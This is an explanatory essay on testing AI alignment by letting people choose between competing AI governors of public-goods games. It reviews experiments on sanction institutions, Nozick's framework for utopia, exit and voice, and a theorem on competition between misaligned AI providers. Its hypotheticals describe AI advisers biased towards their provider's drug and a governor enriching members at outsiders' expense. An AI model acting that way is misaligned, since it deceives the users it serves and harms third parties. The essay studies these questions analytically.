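# Letting people choose among competing AI governors as a test of alignment

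## What it means to choose an AI governor

An AI governor is an AI system that sets or applies the rules of a group. It might decide which members to fine, or how to divide what the group has earned. Researchers have begun to put such systems in charge of small groups playing games for money. A governor is aligned, roughly, if it works for the people under it. One proposed test of this is to run several governors side by side, let people move between them, and see which one they end up under.

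In a hypothetical experiment, twelve people choose between two AI governors. Each round, every person picks a governor to live under, receives 20 tokens that convert into cash, and decides how many to pay into a pot shared with everyone who picked the same governor. One governor fines members who pay in little. The other gives bonuses to members who pay in a lot and never fines anyone. At the end of the round, everyone sees what people paid in and earned under both governors, then chooses again. After thirty rounds, ten of the twelve might live under the governor that fines.

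The numbers come from a 2006 experiment in which players could move between groups with and without sanctions (rewards or fines that depend on what a player paid in). Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). No AI took part, and the players rewarded and fined one another.

The proposal treats the ten-to-two split as a sign that the fining governor is better aligned. This assumes that the twelve noticed how each governor affected their earnings, attributed those effects to the governor rather than to the other people in its group, and were free to leave. It also assumes that the members' gains did not come from harming people outside the group. The question is when these assumptions hold and how anyone running such a test could tell.

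### Where the proposal comes from

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) come close to treating the proposed test as the definition of alignment. They describe value alignment as the problem of building AI whose behaviour humans prefer, and they trained an AI to divide the proceeds of a four-player game so that a majority of players would vote for its scheme. A project in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* is closer to the case of the twelve. It examines whether people would voluntarily join an institution where only an algorithm can punish.

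*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for trusting choice. In its model, a user faces several AI systems whose aims all differ from hers. She works out how well she would do with each and then deals only with the best. The paper proves that she ends up about as well off as with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that her interests lie close to some weighted mix of the systems' aims. Its example is a doctor who consults medical AIs, each biased towards one drug company's products. Averaging the AIs' aims cancels the biases and leaves the doctor's aim of treating patients well.

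Suppose the user were doing badly. Because her interests are a weighted mix of the providers' aims, an outcome that is better for her must also be better for at least one provider, by that provider's own measure. That provider could gain by switching to serving her faithfully and winning her business, so the bad outcome is not stable.

Applying the result to governors takes some care, because the user in the model evaluates every system correctly before she chooses, and her choice doesn't affect anyone else's results. But twelve people sharing a pot learn from a few noisy rounds, and each person's earnings depend on who else joined. The systems in the theorem also stay misaligned throughout, even though the outcome is good. So even in the ideal case, being chosen is evidence of how a system behaves while it has rivals, and much weaker evidence of how it would behave without them.

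### The public goods game

The shared pot is what gives a governor something to do. It turns the situation into a public goods game, in which each player keeps money or pays it into a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whatever each of them paid in. With 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6, a player *i* who pays in *c<sub>i</sub>* tokens ends the round with

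$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

where *n* is the number of players in the group. The first part, 20 − *c<sub>i</sub>*, is what the player kept. The rest is an equal share of the enlarged pot.

Now put all twelve people in one group. A player who pays in 20 tokens turns them into 32, but the 32 go to twelve people, and the giver gets back 32/12, or 2.67. That is a loss of 17.33 tokens. If all twelve pay in everything, though, the pot holds 240 tokens, the multiplier makes it 384, and each player takes home 32 instead of 20. What one player earns therefore looks like this:

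| | The other eleven keep everything | The other eleven pay in everything |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps all 20 | 20 | 49.33 |
| Player pays in all 20 | 2.67 | 32 |

In either column, a player ends up with 17.33 more tokens by keeping than by paying, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything. Economists use the term "free rider" for a player who takes a share of the pot while paying in little or nothing. If all twelve players reason this way, each gets 20 tokens, 12 fewer than if they had all paid in everything.

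The same trap exists whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players, the condition that *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) gives for a game of this kind. Within that range, each token contributed benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. Real players rarely start by contributing nothing, but their contributions move towards zero over time. When Koster and colleagues shared the pot equally, contributions fell over the ten rounds.

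In a test with free movement, the group size *n* is the number of people who currently live under a given governor, and giving costs more as *n* grows. Under a governor with three members, someone who contributes 20 tokens gets 10.67 back and loses 9.33. Under one with nine members, the same contribution costs 16.44. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, notes that such a design favours cooperation in small groups, even though full cooperation pays everyone 32 at any size. A governor with few members therefore has an easier job, and high contributions under it may be partly due to its small size.

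### What a governor adds

An institution is a set of rules under which a group interacts, whoever or whatever enforces them. *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019), a survey of 38 experiments, counts a rule as an institution if it changes the players' payoffs or the moves open to them. For example, a fine on free riding changes the payoffs, while a rule that makes everyone contribute removes the option of contributing nothing.

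In the group of twelve, a player who withholds one token gains about 0.87 tokens, because contributing it would have returned only 0.13. If a governor takes one token for each token withheld, the penalty is larger than the gain. A lone free rider then ends with 29.33 tokens instead of 49.33, which is less than the 32 from contributing.

But the fine helps only if people respond to it. Suppose six of the twelve go on keeping everything and nobody receives the money from the fines. The six who pay in earn 16 tokens each. The other six earn 36 each but lose 20 to the fine, so they also end up with 16. The average member is 10 tokens worse off than with no fine.

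A bonus of a little over 0.87 tokens for every token paid in would create the same incentive as the fine. But once everybody cooperates, the governor that fines has nobody left to fine, while the governor that pays bonuses must pay at least 208 tokens every round while cooperation lasts.

An AI governor also takes over punishment, a job that people are tempted to leave to others. In the 2006 experiment, a member gave up one token to take three from someone else. The whole group benefited but only the punisher gave up tokens, so members could free ride on punishment too. With an AI in charge, no member has to give up anything to punish others, though members do have to live with the AI's decisions.

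### Voting and moving

People can choose a governor together or one by one. Koster and colleagues had groups of four play ten rounds under each of two schemes, then vote on which to play again for extra pay. Dannenberg and Gallier call this majority voting, and its result binds everyone. The alternative is voting with one's feet, where a rule applies only to the individuals who chose it. They note that people who vote with their feet determine with certainty which rules apply to them, while casting a ballot only changes the odds.

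If seven of the twelve prefer the governor that fines and five prefer the one that gives bonuses, a vote leaves all twelve living under fines, including the five who didn't want them. With free movement, seven live under one governor and five under the other, so everyone gets the governor they prefer. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described citizens picking the community that best suits their preferences for public goods, a line that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach quote at the start of a paper on voting with one's feet.

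Voting and moving each have a drawback as ways to judge governors. A ballot compares two governors on the same four people, so a difference in earnings can't come from a difference in membership, but a single vote may change nothing, so a voter has less reason to be careful with it. A move directly affects the person who makes it, but it also changes both the group they leave and the group they join, so by round thirty the governors are no longer working with comparable people.

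The act of choosing can itself also change behaviour. According to Dannenberg and Gallier, a choice gives group members information about what their partners want, and having had a say can strengthen their sense of belonging to the group. A governor may therefore do better if people chose it than if someone imposed it on them.

### What people say and what they pick

Either method records a revealed preference, which is what people choose when the choice affects them. A stated preference is what they say they would choose. The students in the 2006 experiment took home about €24 on average for two and a half hours, and those who chose a bad group earned less. A survey respondent who says she would never let an algorithm fine her loses nothing if her prediction is wrong.

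People seem to misjudge how an AI manager affects them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, had 504 online workers do paid work under either an AI or a human manager, and found no significant difference in performance, motivation, commitment or perceived fairness. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, people who only imagine an algorithmic manager predict lower commitment and less fairness. Employees of companies that already use such managers report gains in motivation and performance, which the experiment did not reproduce either. None of the 504 workers got to choose a manager, so the study leaves open which one they would have picked.

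A revealed preference can also mislead, because people can only pick from what is on offer and may choose one option out of dislike for the other. In *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice*, an experiment on who should punish free riders, players chose between punishing one another and leaving punishment to a rule-following computer. When reports of what others had contributed were unreliable, players may have chosen the computer partly because they were reluctant to punish others themselves, even where the computer's information was just as faulty.

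Free choices can also add up to a result that nobody wanted. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford retells the writer Tom Slee's argument about small shops that close while the chains survive. Each customer chose freely where to shop, but that doesn't mean customers wanted a town with only chains.

### What "aligned" means for a governor

Testing whether people choose aligned governors requires a definition of "aligned" that doesn't depend on their choice. A workable one is that a governor is aligned if it serves the interests of those it governs without harming others. Koster and colleagues instead define an aligned AI as one whose behaviour people prefer. Under that definition, whichever governor people choose is aligned, so no result could count against the test.

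People can choose a governor that is against their interests. A governor that lets free riders keep their 49 tokens is pleasant to live under for a round or two, but bad for its members once the pot has emptied. The second half of the definition matters just as much. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects to aligning an AI agent with a single user because this ignores the costs to third parties, and a group can push costs onto outsiders as easily as one person can. If a third governor paid each member five extra tokens a round and took them from people outside the game, all twelve members might well move to it. They would all gain, but the governor would fail the definition. The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes the related argument, in the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, that the operation of an AI system needs to be justified to those its actions affect.

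The definition leaves open how to weigh one member's interests against another's, and over what period. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that "misalignment" sometimes means missing a specified target and sometimes means causing harm, and that it is easy to reconstruct the intended target once the outcome is known. It proposes fixing the target in advance. For a test of governors, that means writing down before the first round whose earnings count, over how many rounds, and which outsiders to check on. Otherwise the organisers can find a satisfying explanation for a ten-to-two split whichever way it falls.

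Even with the target fixed, many people may choose a governor for reasons that have little to do with how well it serves them. Sorting occurs when different kinds of people gather under different governors, so a newcomer who seems to be choosing better rules may be choosing more generous neighbours. A first-impression effect occurs when a label, an expectation or the first few rounds influence choices that people make much later. Lock-in keeps people under a governor they want to leave, because moving costs too much or makes sense only if the others move too.

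## Experiments in which people moved between rule systems

The economists Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran the 2006 experiment on which the example of the twelve is based. Earlier experiments had found that people contribute more when they can fine one another, but in those the experimenter imposed the system of fines and nobody could leave. The 2006 experiment tested whether people would choose a group with fines when they could join one without them. They might not, because a fine costs both the person who imposes it and the person who pays it, and because a cooperative group that anyone can join may fill up with free riders.

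### The 2006 experiment

The 84 participants played anonymously in seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round, players first chose between an institution with sanctions and one without. They then played the public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice, using the usual 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6.

Next, all twelve received another 20 tokens. Players in the sanction-free institution could only keep them. Players in the sanctioning institution saw what each of the other members had paid in and could spend tokens on rewards or fines. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, while a token spent on a fine took three from its target. At the end of the round, everyone saw what each player in both institutions had paid in and earned.

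If the members of an institution pay in *c* tokens on average, each of them earns on average

$$40 + 0.6c$$

minus whatever the fines cost. A group of free riders who fine nobody therefore earns 40 tokens each, and a group that pays in everything earns 52.

In the first round, only 36.9% of players chose sanctions. They contributed more than the others (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but fined each other so heavily that they earned less (38.1 against 44.4). Free riders earned the least of anyone under sanctions (30.2 tokens) and the most of anyone without them (49.7). Anyone copying the most successful players would have joined the sanction-free institution and contributed nothing, and in the second round more people did so.

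As free riders arrived in the institution without sanctions, they had fewer contributors to exploit, so their earnings fell. Under sanctions, contributions rose and fines became rare. From the fifth round on, people who contributed at least 15 tokens under sanctions earned more than free riders did without them, and players began to switch institutions. By the last round, 92.9% had chosen sanctions, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 tokens on average.

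Accounts differ slightly on the final contributions of the few who stayed in the group without sanctions. Gürerk reports zero, while Lo Iacono and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, list 3.21 tokens. They also list final earnings of 51.39 tokens with sanctions and 41.93 without, so those who stayed behind earned nearly a fifth less than they could have.

In the first round, only eleven of the 84 players joined the sanctioning institution, paid in at least 15 tokens and spent their own money on fining others. Players who moved there later adapted quickly. About 80% of them paid in more than they had the round before, and 27% went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Because this compares the same people one round apart, the rules must have changed their behaviour, although the first players to choose sanctions were already more generous than the rest.

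Most newcomers also began punishing at once, even though they would have earned more by leaving punishment to others. The earnings they gave up shrank as the game went on. Over the last ten rounds, contributors who punished earned 98.7% of what contributors who didn't earned, because there was little left to punish.

### Seven more laboratories

The original experiment had only seven groups, and its result would not have been statistically significant if the sanction-free institution had done better in just one of them by a large enough margin. Lo Iacono and colleagues therefore recruited 1,008 people for their replication, 144 in each laboratory, and used the original software and instructions. They set three criteria in advance for the final round: most players had to choose sanctions (at least 75% overall, and a majority in significantly more than half of the groups), and players under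 sanctions had to contribute more than those without, and also earn more.

| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Paid in under sanctions, last round | Earned under sanctions, last round | Earned without sanctions, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 experiment | 36.9% | 92.9% | 19.29 | 51.39 | 41.93 |
| Bologna | 59.0% | 81.3% | 16.12 | 48.03 | 41.79 |
| Nuremberg | 54.9% | 88.2% | 18.86 | 50.58 | 42.04 |
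| Oxford | 56.9% | 63.9% | 14.36 | 42.59 | 41.31 |
| Utrecht | 56.3% | 91.7% | 18.19 | 49.06 | 41.28 |
| Valencia | 68.8% | 91.7% | 10.67 | 45.29 | 40.78 |
| Warsaw | 52.8% | 83.3% | 18.02 | 45.79 | 41.42 |
| Zurich | 60.4% | 96.5% | 19.76 | 50.07 | 41.17 |

Five laboratories met all three criteria. Oxford did not meet the first, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was too small to be statistically significant. By the formula above, players in Warsaw paid in enough to earn 50.8 tokens each if nobody had punished anyone, but they earned 5 fewer. The loss was 6 tokens in Oxford and less than 2 in every other laboratory. People in these two cities cooperated under sanctions, but in the last round they spent much of the gain on fining each other. Over the rounds after the fifth, sanctions still left them about 3 tokens a round better off.

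In 2006 almost two thirds of players began by avoiding sanctions, which made it look as if players had overcome a dislike of them. But as the table shows, a majority started under sanctions in all seven replications, and in Valencia and Zurich that majority was statistically significant. First-round earnings can't explain the difference, since players under sanctions initially earned less everywhere.

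Dannenberg and Gallier's survey finds that people's first choices often split about as evenly as coin flips would. In the experiments where people moved freely within a shared population, an average of 43% chose the institution meant to support cooperation when they first had the chance, and 84% chose it at the last opportunity. People's first choices in a test of AI governors are therefore likely to provide little information about the governors.

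In both Valencia and Utrecht, 132 of 144 players ended up under sanctions. The two institutions therefore had the same choice share (the fraction of people who pick an option), but players contributed 18 of their 20 tokens in Utrecht and fewer than 11 in Valencia.

Choosing sanctions in Valencia was still sensible, because people earned 4.5 tokens more with sanctions than they would have without, though 6.7 tokens less than they would have under full cooperation. A choice share measures how many people prefer an option to its rival, so a mediocre institution can win nearly everyone if the rival is bad enough. Someone who knew only that 92% had picked an AI governor could not tell whether people under it were faring like those in Utrecht or those in Valencia.

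### Votes against sanctions

Other experiments had the opposite result. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation*, had people play ten rounds with fines and ten without, in pairs that changed every round. The players then voted on which version to use for one last round, with stakes ten times as high. In the four sessions where nobody met the same partner twice, there was never a majority for fines, and one session voted unanimously against them. When partners could meet again by chance, only one in nine groups of voters favoured fines.

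These voters had tried both systems and seen a summary of their own earnings. The more money fines had cost a group, the fewer of its members voted for them. Botelho and colleagues also reexamined data from two well-known experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which fines had raised contributions. In the experiment with ten rounds of fines, cooperation was nearly complete by the end, but the fining needed to achieve this had reduced total earnings by 12.5% to 17%.

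Both the players who voted against fines and those who migrated towards them in 2006 seem to have wanted to earn more. In 2006, a few rounds of expensive fines led to more than twenty rounds in which fining cost little. A player in Botelho's pairs who fined a free rider never got that money back, because any improvement in the free rider's behaviour benefited the next partner. With a single round left to play, a fine could not increase later cooperation.

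A 2010 experiment by Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, which Dannenberg and Gallier summarise, is harder to explain by earnings. Groups of four chose between no sanctions, rewards and fines, voting until they all agreed, and then had to live with the result for ten rounds. When sanctions were weak, the groups chose as follows:

| | Share of groups choosing it | Share of tokens paid in |
|---|---|---|
| No sanctions | 62% | 27% |
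| Rewards | 25% | 43% |
| Fines | 13% | 81% |

Earnings followed the same order as contributions, so the most profitable system was the least popular. The few groups that chose fines may have been unusually cooperative to begin with, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the experimenters made sanctions more powerful, 85% of groups chose rewards and none chose fines.

One difference from the 2006 experiment is that players voted on the rules. In 2006, the third of players who wanted sanctions could set them up on their own, and everyone else could watch what happened. A majority vote would have rejected sanctions, and nobody would have discovered their benefits.

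*Voting on Sanctioning Institutions in Open and Closed Communities* (Cobo-Reyes, Katz and colleagues, 2019) found that the freedom to move also changes how people vote. Every five rounds, players voted on whether to punish each other or pay a fixed fee for automatic fines. Some groups were closed, while in others people could come and go. In groups that had cooperated well from the start, 84% of the later votes went to peer punishment when the group was closed, but only 54% when it was open and newcomers could disrupt that cooperation. In groups that had started badly the pattern reversed, with 33% for peer punishment when closed and 46% when open.

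Experience also affects which system people choose. In an experiment by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, between 14% and 25% of groups voted for peer fines the first time and between 50% and 67% the second time. Dannenberg and Gallier conclude that people learn faster when they vote more often, try both systems first and see how other groups are doing. Sutter's groups chose only once, before the ten rounds began, while players in the 2006 experiment had 30 chances to choose and saw results from both systems every round.

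The remaining difference is cost. Many people oppose an institution with a fixed cost even where the extra cooperation would often pay for it. In another experiment in the survey, groups could adopt a rule that let them vote to expel a member. The share of groups using the rule rose from 30% to 96% when it was free, and from 4% to 52% when it carried a fixed fee. An AI governor that charges a visible fee may therefore lose members to one that takes more from them in ways they don't notice.

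Dannenberg and Gallier are confident that people will solve a cooperation problem if they choose repeatedly, the institution removes everyone's incentive to free ride, and it isn't too expensive. They expect difficulties if any of these conditions is missing. A test of AI governors can guarantee repeated choice, but the other two conditions depend on the governors.

### What people like in an institution

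People care about whom an institution punishes. Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote separately on whether members could fine those who contributed less than average, about average or more than average. At first, at least half the groups banned all fines. By the end, 85% to 90% allowed fines for contributing less than average.

People also dislike exemptions. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players form a coalition whose members had to contribute everything, while anyone outside it could still share in the proceeds. Players often refused to form a coalition that left somebody out, even when doing so would have made them money, and they refused more often as the game went on. An AI governor that exempts a few members could therefore be unpopular even if everyone in its group is better off with it than without it.

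Rewards are sometimes more popular than their results justify. In a 2014 follow-up to the 2006 experiment, the same three economists offered some players a choice between no sanctions and rewards only. About 80% chose rewards throughout, yet they contributed only 52% of their tokens, and that share gradually fell. Other players chose between no sanctions and fines only. Only a third chose fines at first, but 90% were choosing them by the end, and those players were then contributing all their tokens.

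The rewards were attractive because each was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver. But people usually gave them to members who were already cooperating, so free riders faced little penalty. If one AI governor gives bonuses and another fines free riders, the first could be more popular for many rounds while achieving less.

### Moving to a central authority

In nearly all of these experiments, either the players did the punishing or a fixed rule did it automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a particular enforcer was good at the job. Dannenberg and Gallier name only two exceptions in their survey, and one of them is the nearest human equivalent of a test of AI governors.

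Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, divided 330 people in Bonn into 30 populations, each with ten citizens and one authority picked at random. Over 32 rounds, the citizens chose among three institutions every four rounds. One had no fines, one let citizens fine each other, and in the third only the authority could impose fines. The authority earned the average of what its citizens made before fines, so it gained when they contributed more. It paid nothing for the fines it imposed because the citizens shared that cost. Its information was no better than theirs, and its fines were no stronger.

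The experimenters varied how reliable that information was. Reports of what people had paid in were always correct for some populations, correct nine times in ten for others, and correct only half the time for the rest. Unreliable reports make enforcement more expensive, and Nicklisch and colleagues work out by how much. With *c* members and a probability *λ* that a report is correct, the smallest fine that removes the gain from free riding is

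$$f = \frac{10c - 16}{c\,(11\lambda - 1)}$$

tokens for each token that a member appears to have withheld. For ten members this comes to 0.84 tokens when reports are always correct, 0.94 when they are correct nine times in ten and 1.87 when they are correct half the time. The fine has to grow because false reports let some free riders escape and make some contributors look guilty.

Even if all ten members contributed everything, fines at these rates would still hit some of them by mistake. Including the cost of imposing the fines, each member would lose about 1.4 tokens a round if one report in ten were false. If half the reports were false, each would lose about 13.7 tokens, more than the 12 they gain from full cooperation, so strict enforcement wouldn't be worthwhile even under a well-meaning authority.

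The citizens' choices fit this reasoning fairly well. When information was perfect, the most common choice was to let citizens fine each other. When half the reports were false, it was to have no fines. When accuracy was in between, the three institutions attracted similar numbers of citizens, with the authority slightly ahead over the whole game.

Punishment of contributors drove people away. Citizens were more likely to switch from peer punishment to an authority, or the reverse, if the system they were in had fined contributors. How harshly each system punished free riders had no clear effect on which one they chose. Authorities had an advantage because they kept fines close to the minimum that deters free riding, while citizens punished more harshly than necessary. When one in ten reports was false, people who contributed everything received almost twice as much punishment from their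 peers as from an authority.

Nicklisch and colleagues called an authority "good" if it punished apparent contributors less often than the citizens in its population did, and "bad" otherwise. When one report in ten was false, good authorities became clearly the most popular institution by the end, while bad ones attracted few people and couldn't keep them. Most of the time, more than half of the people under bad authorities had only just arrived.

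This is the best evidence so far that people who can move freely will tell a better enforcer from a worse one. But it comes from only ten populations at each level of accuracy, and only four of the ten with occasional false reports had a good authority. The result also depended on the alternatives. When information was perfect, even good authorities failed to attract a majority, because citizens could handle enforcement well enough themselves. If few people choose an AI governor, the reason could likewise be that they have little need for one.

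### One enforcer in place of many

Peer punishment depends on who joins. The sanctioning institution of 2006 needed its eleven founders, and a group without such people might never have started to cooperate. A central enforcer can impose fines from the first round, whoever joins. That should shorten the costly opening phase, though it doesn't make people trust the enforcer sooner. In Bonn, 7% to 21% of citizens chose the authority at the first opportunity.

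The drawback of a central authority is that enforcement depends on one decision-maker. Among peers, a member who fines contributors is one of several enforcers, and the others can fine that member in turn. Citizens under an authority could only leave. Departures are therefore more informative than they are among peers, because a run of them points to one enforcer's conduct. A test that makes leaving difficult also removes the members' only protection, which is the check under study.

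Some of the benefit that people attribute to central enforcement may come from clearer expectations. In an experiment by Fehr and Williams, the other exception that Dannenberg and Gallier name, players chose among four institutions. One had no punishment, and one had ordinary peer punishment. In the other two, members first said what they thought everyone should contribute and saw the average answer, and then either punished each other or left punishment to one person they had elected.

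Within a few rounds, almost everyone was in one of the last two institutions, split about evenly, and contributing more than 90% of their tokens. Hardly anybody chose ordinary peer punishment. Electing an enforcer added little to the appeal of an institution where people were already told what others expected of them. If only one of two AI governors announces its standard in advance, people may prefer it because of the announcement, even if both fine people in the same way.

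A single enforcer may also take time to learn the job. Gürerk ran a further experiment in which only team leaders could reward or punish, and each chose which of the two to use. Nearly all of them began with rewards, and their teams did better at first. Later, teams under punishment overtook those under rewards, where cooperation collapsed, and most leaders switched to punishment. An AI governor that adjusts its rules as it goes could follow a similar path, so members who judge it in round five could be judging different rules from those who judge it in round twenty-five.

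The Bonn experiment also never had good and bad authorities compete for the same people, which is the comparison the proposed test is about. Each population had one authority, and a citizen who disliked it could move only to peer punishment or to no punishment.

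## Deciding what the choice is supposed to measure

Anyone who reports that ten of twelve people chose a governor has to say what that number is meant to measure. It might measure the members' earnings under that governor, or their informed preference, meaning the governor they would pick if they knew everything relevant about each one. Some readers will take it as a sign that the governor treats its members fairly relative to one another, and others as a sign that it harms nobody inside or outside the group.

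A small example shows how these four quantities can differ. Two governors each require every member to contribute all 20 of their tokens. Under the plain governor, the pot grows by the usual factor of 1.6 and is split equally, so each member gets 32 tokens. The doubling governor has found a way to double the pot, so its members average 40 tokens, but its method costs each of twenty people outside the game 10 tokens. It also splits the pot unequally. When all twelve players live under it, ten get 41 tokens and two get 35.

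Since 35 is still more than 32, all twelve move to the doubling governor. They know nothing about the outsiders. Suppose seven of them would go back if they knew.

| | Plain governor | Doubling governor |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose it | 0 | 12 |
| Average earnings of a member | 32 | 40 |
| Players who would choose it if fully informed | 7 | 5 |
| Gap between best-paid and worst-paid member | 0 | 6 |
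| Total loss to outsiders | 0 | 200 |

The unanimous choice matches only the ranking by earnings. The twelve members gain 96 tokens in total, less than half of what the outsiders lose.

Free movement does limit how unfair the doubling governor can be, because its two less favoured members would leave if it paid them less than the 32 tokens the rival offers. Beyond that minimum for each member, the governor can divide the money in any way. The outsiders lack even this protection because they have no membership to give up.

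An organiser can also measure three of the four quantities without asking anyone to choose. The software records what each member earned and how far apart the earnings were, and the organiser can count the outsiders' losses. The fourth quantity, informed preference, does not appear in any record of tokens. A choice share is therefore most useful as an estimate of informed preference, and is a poor substitute for direct measurements of the other three.

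### The case for choice

An organiser who ranks governors by average earnings has already decided that average earnings are what matters. A member might accept a little less money to avoid being fined by mistake, or might need a steady income more than a high one. She knows this about herself and the organiser doesn't. She also has a reason to think about her choice, because she lives with the result. Choice lets each member apply her own standard, so nobody has to build a theory of what is good for people into the test.

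The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else. Nozick wanted to show that such a state could also be inspiring. People could found whatever communities they liked inside it, from communes to capitalist towns, and leave any that didn't suit them. He called this arrangement a framework for utopia.

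Robert Nozick's main premise is that people differ too much for one community to suit everyone. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) describes how he listed dozens of people, including Socrates, Picasso, Elizabeth Taylor and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for them all. He thought that even if such a life existed, letting people try out communities would be the best way to find it.

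The other premise is that we don't know what the best society would be. Nozick asked his readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his framework as a discovery procedure. Communities compete for members, and those that serve people well tend to survive or be imitated. The designers of an AI governor are in much the same position as the cavemen, and their ignorance is a strong argument for letting people try several governors.

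In *The framework for utopia*, Bader calls an association stable if none of its members can imagine another one that they would rather join and that they believe would itself be stable. We can infer that a stable association is the best one by its own members' standards, but only if moving is no burden and nobody is forced to stay. Otherwise, people may be staying only because they are locked in.

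Stability in this sense doesn't depend on size. In a 1978 essay, Nozick asked how many people would choose to live under socialism if they had a reasonably attractive alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took Israel's kibbutzim as a fair test and noted that about 6% of the country's adults had chosen them. That figure gives some indication of how many people want to live on a kibbutz. It doesn't show that a kibbutz is worse than a town, because the 6% may be living exactly where they want to.

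Likewise, if ten players choose the governor that imposes fines, the two who stay with the one that pays bonuses may have found the governor that suits them best. Nozick's argument is a good reason to offer people several governors and see who stays with which, but a weaker reason to declare the one with the most members the winner.

The argument also doesn't protect outsiders. Bader explains that the framework can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not about how other people live, because those preferences conflict. Nozick therefore needed the minimal state, rather than competition for members, to stop communities from using force on one another. An organiser who borrows his theory needs a separate way to protect people outside the groups.

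### Exit and voice

People can respond to a bad governor by moving away or by staying and pressing it to change. The economist Albert Hirschman, writing about organisations in 1970, called these two responses exit and voice. Each also offers a possible reason to accept a governor's authority.

The essay *The global competition between exit- and voice-based legitimacy* uses breakfast cereal to explain the difference. Nobody voted for Kellogg's, but you chose the cornflakes and could have chosen something else. The essay argues that Dubai's government has the same kind of justification, since people from all over the world chose to move there. An elected government can instead point out that its citizens voted for it.

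Both justifications are weaker than they look. A voter on the losing side lives under rules she voted against. The argument from exit assumes that people can easily switch countries, although moving is expensive and disruptive even for the rich. Software can make switching between AI governors almost effortless, so a test avoids much of that objection, at least while the governors control only tokens in a game.

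Exit has other weaknesses, even when moving is easy. A departure shows a governor that someone was unhappy, but not why. Hirschman also worried that easy exit would weaken voice, because the people most likely to complain would be the first to leave. A vote on an AI's rules, such as the one Koster and colleagues held, at least keeps the critics in the group.

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, defends exit as an effective source of power that takes little effort to use, especially for people who have no voice. He starts from the idea that democracy means including everyone a decision might affect. By that standard, the twenty outsiders in the example have a claim against the doubling governor. An organiser could give them a vote on its rules, but they cannot use exit because they do not live under that governor.

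### When competition produces alignment

Nozick's communities improve because they want members. In the theorem of Collina and colleagues, competition works even on AI providers with other aims, as long as the user's interests lie close to a weighted mix of those aims. To state this exactly, write *u*(*a*, *y*) for how good action *a* is for the user when the world is in state *y*, and *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *y*) for how good it is for provider *i*. The condition is that some set of weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, none of them negative and adding up to 1, satisfies

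$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every state, where *c* is a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the providers' aims. The number *ε* measures how far the user's own aims lie from it. The theorem concerns equilibria, situations in which no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In any equilibrium, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

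The example of the doctor shows how this works with two providers and opposite biases. She can prescribe drug A or drug B. Each is right for half of her patients, and only the AIs can tell which patient needs which. The right drug is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one nothing. Provider A counts the same points, but adds 6 whenever she prescribes drug A and subtracts 6 whenever she prescribes drug B. Provider B does the reverse. Their average scores per patient are as follows:

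| What the doctor prescribes | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 5 | 11 | −1 |
| Always drug B | 5 | −1 | 11 |
| The right drug each time | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If provider A had no rival, it would recommend its own drug to everyone, because 11 is more than 10, and the doctor would be right half the time.

With both providers in the market, she studies how each AI behaves and then uses whichever serves her better. The providers' scores always add up to twice hers, because their biases cancel. So if she were averaging 7 points, at least one provider would be averaging 7 or less. That provider could switch to honest advice, win her business and raise its own score to 10. The same reasoning applies to any average below 10, so no outcome that leaves her there can last.

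The biases don't have to be equal, but they do have to point in different directions. If provider B's were only 3 points, an average that gave B twice the weight would still cancel them out. But if both providers favour drug A, each scores 11 when the doctor always prescribes it and 10 when she gets honest advice, so neither has any reason to be honest. She stays at 5 points, and adding a hundred more providers with the same bias wouldn't help. Here *ε* is 6, so the guarantee is 10 minus 12 points, which is too low to be useful.

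Provider B's behaviour in the good case depends on the fact that it loses points whenever the doctor prescribes drug A, even when she is following somebody else's advice. The model scores providers on what the doctor does and gives them nothing for being chosen in itself, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI governor trained to attract as many members as possible.

It is unclear how often real AI systems would meet the condition, but Collina and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence. They made 100 slightly different AIs by rewording one set of instructions, then looked for the weighted average that came closest to a target set of judgments. On films, where the target was people's average ratings, the weighted average had 71% less error than the best single AI. On moral questions, where the target was itself an AI's answers, it had 52% less. An unweighted average did badly, and on films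 it was worse than the best single AI.

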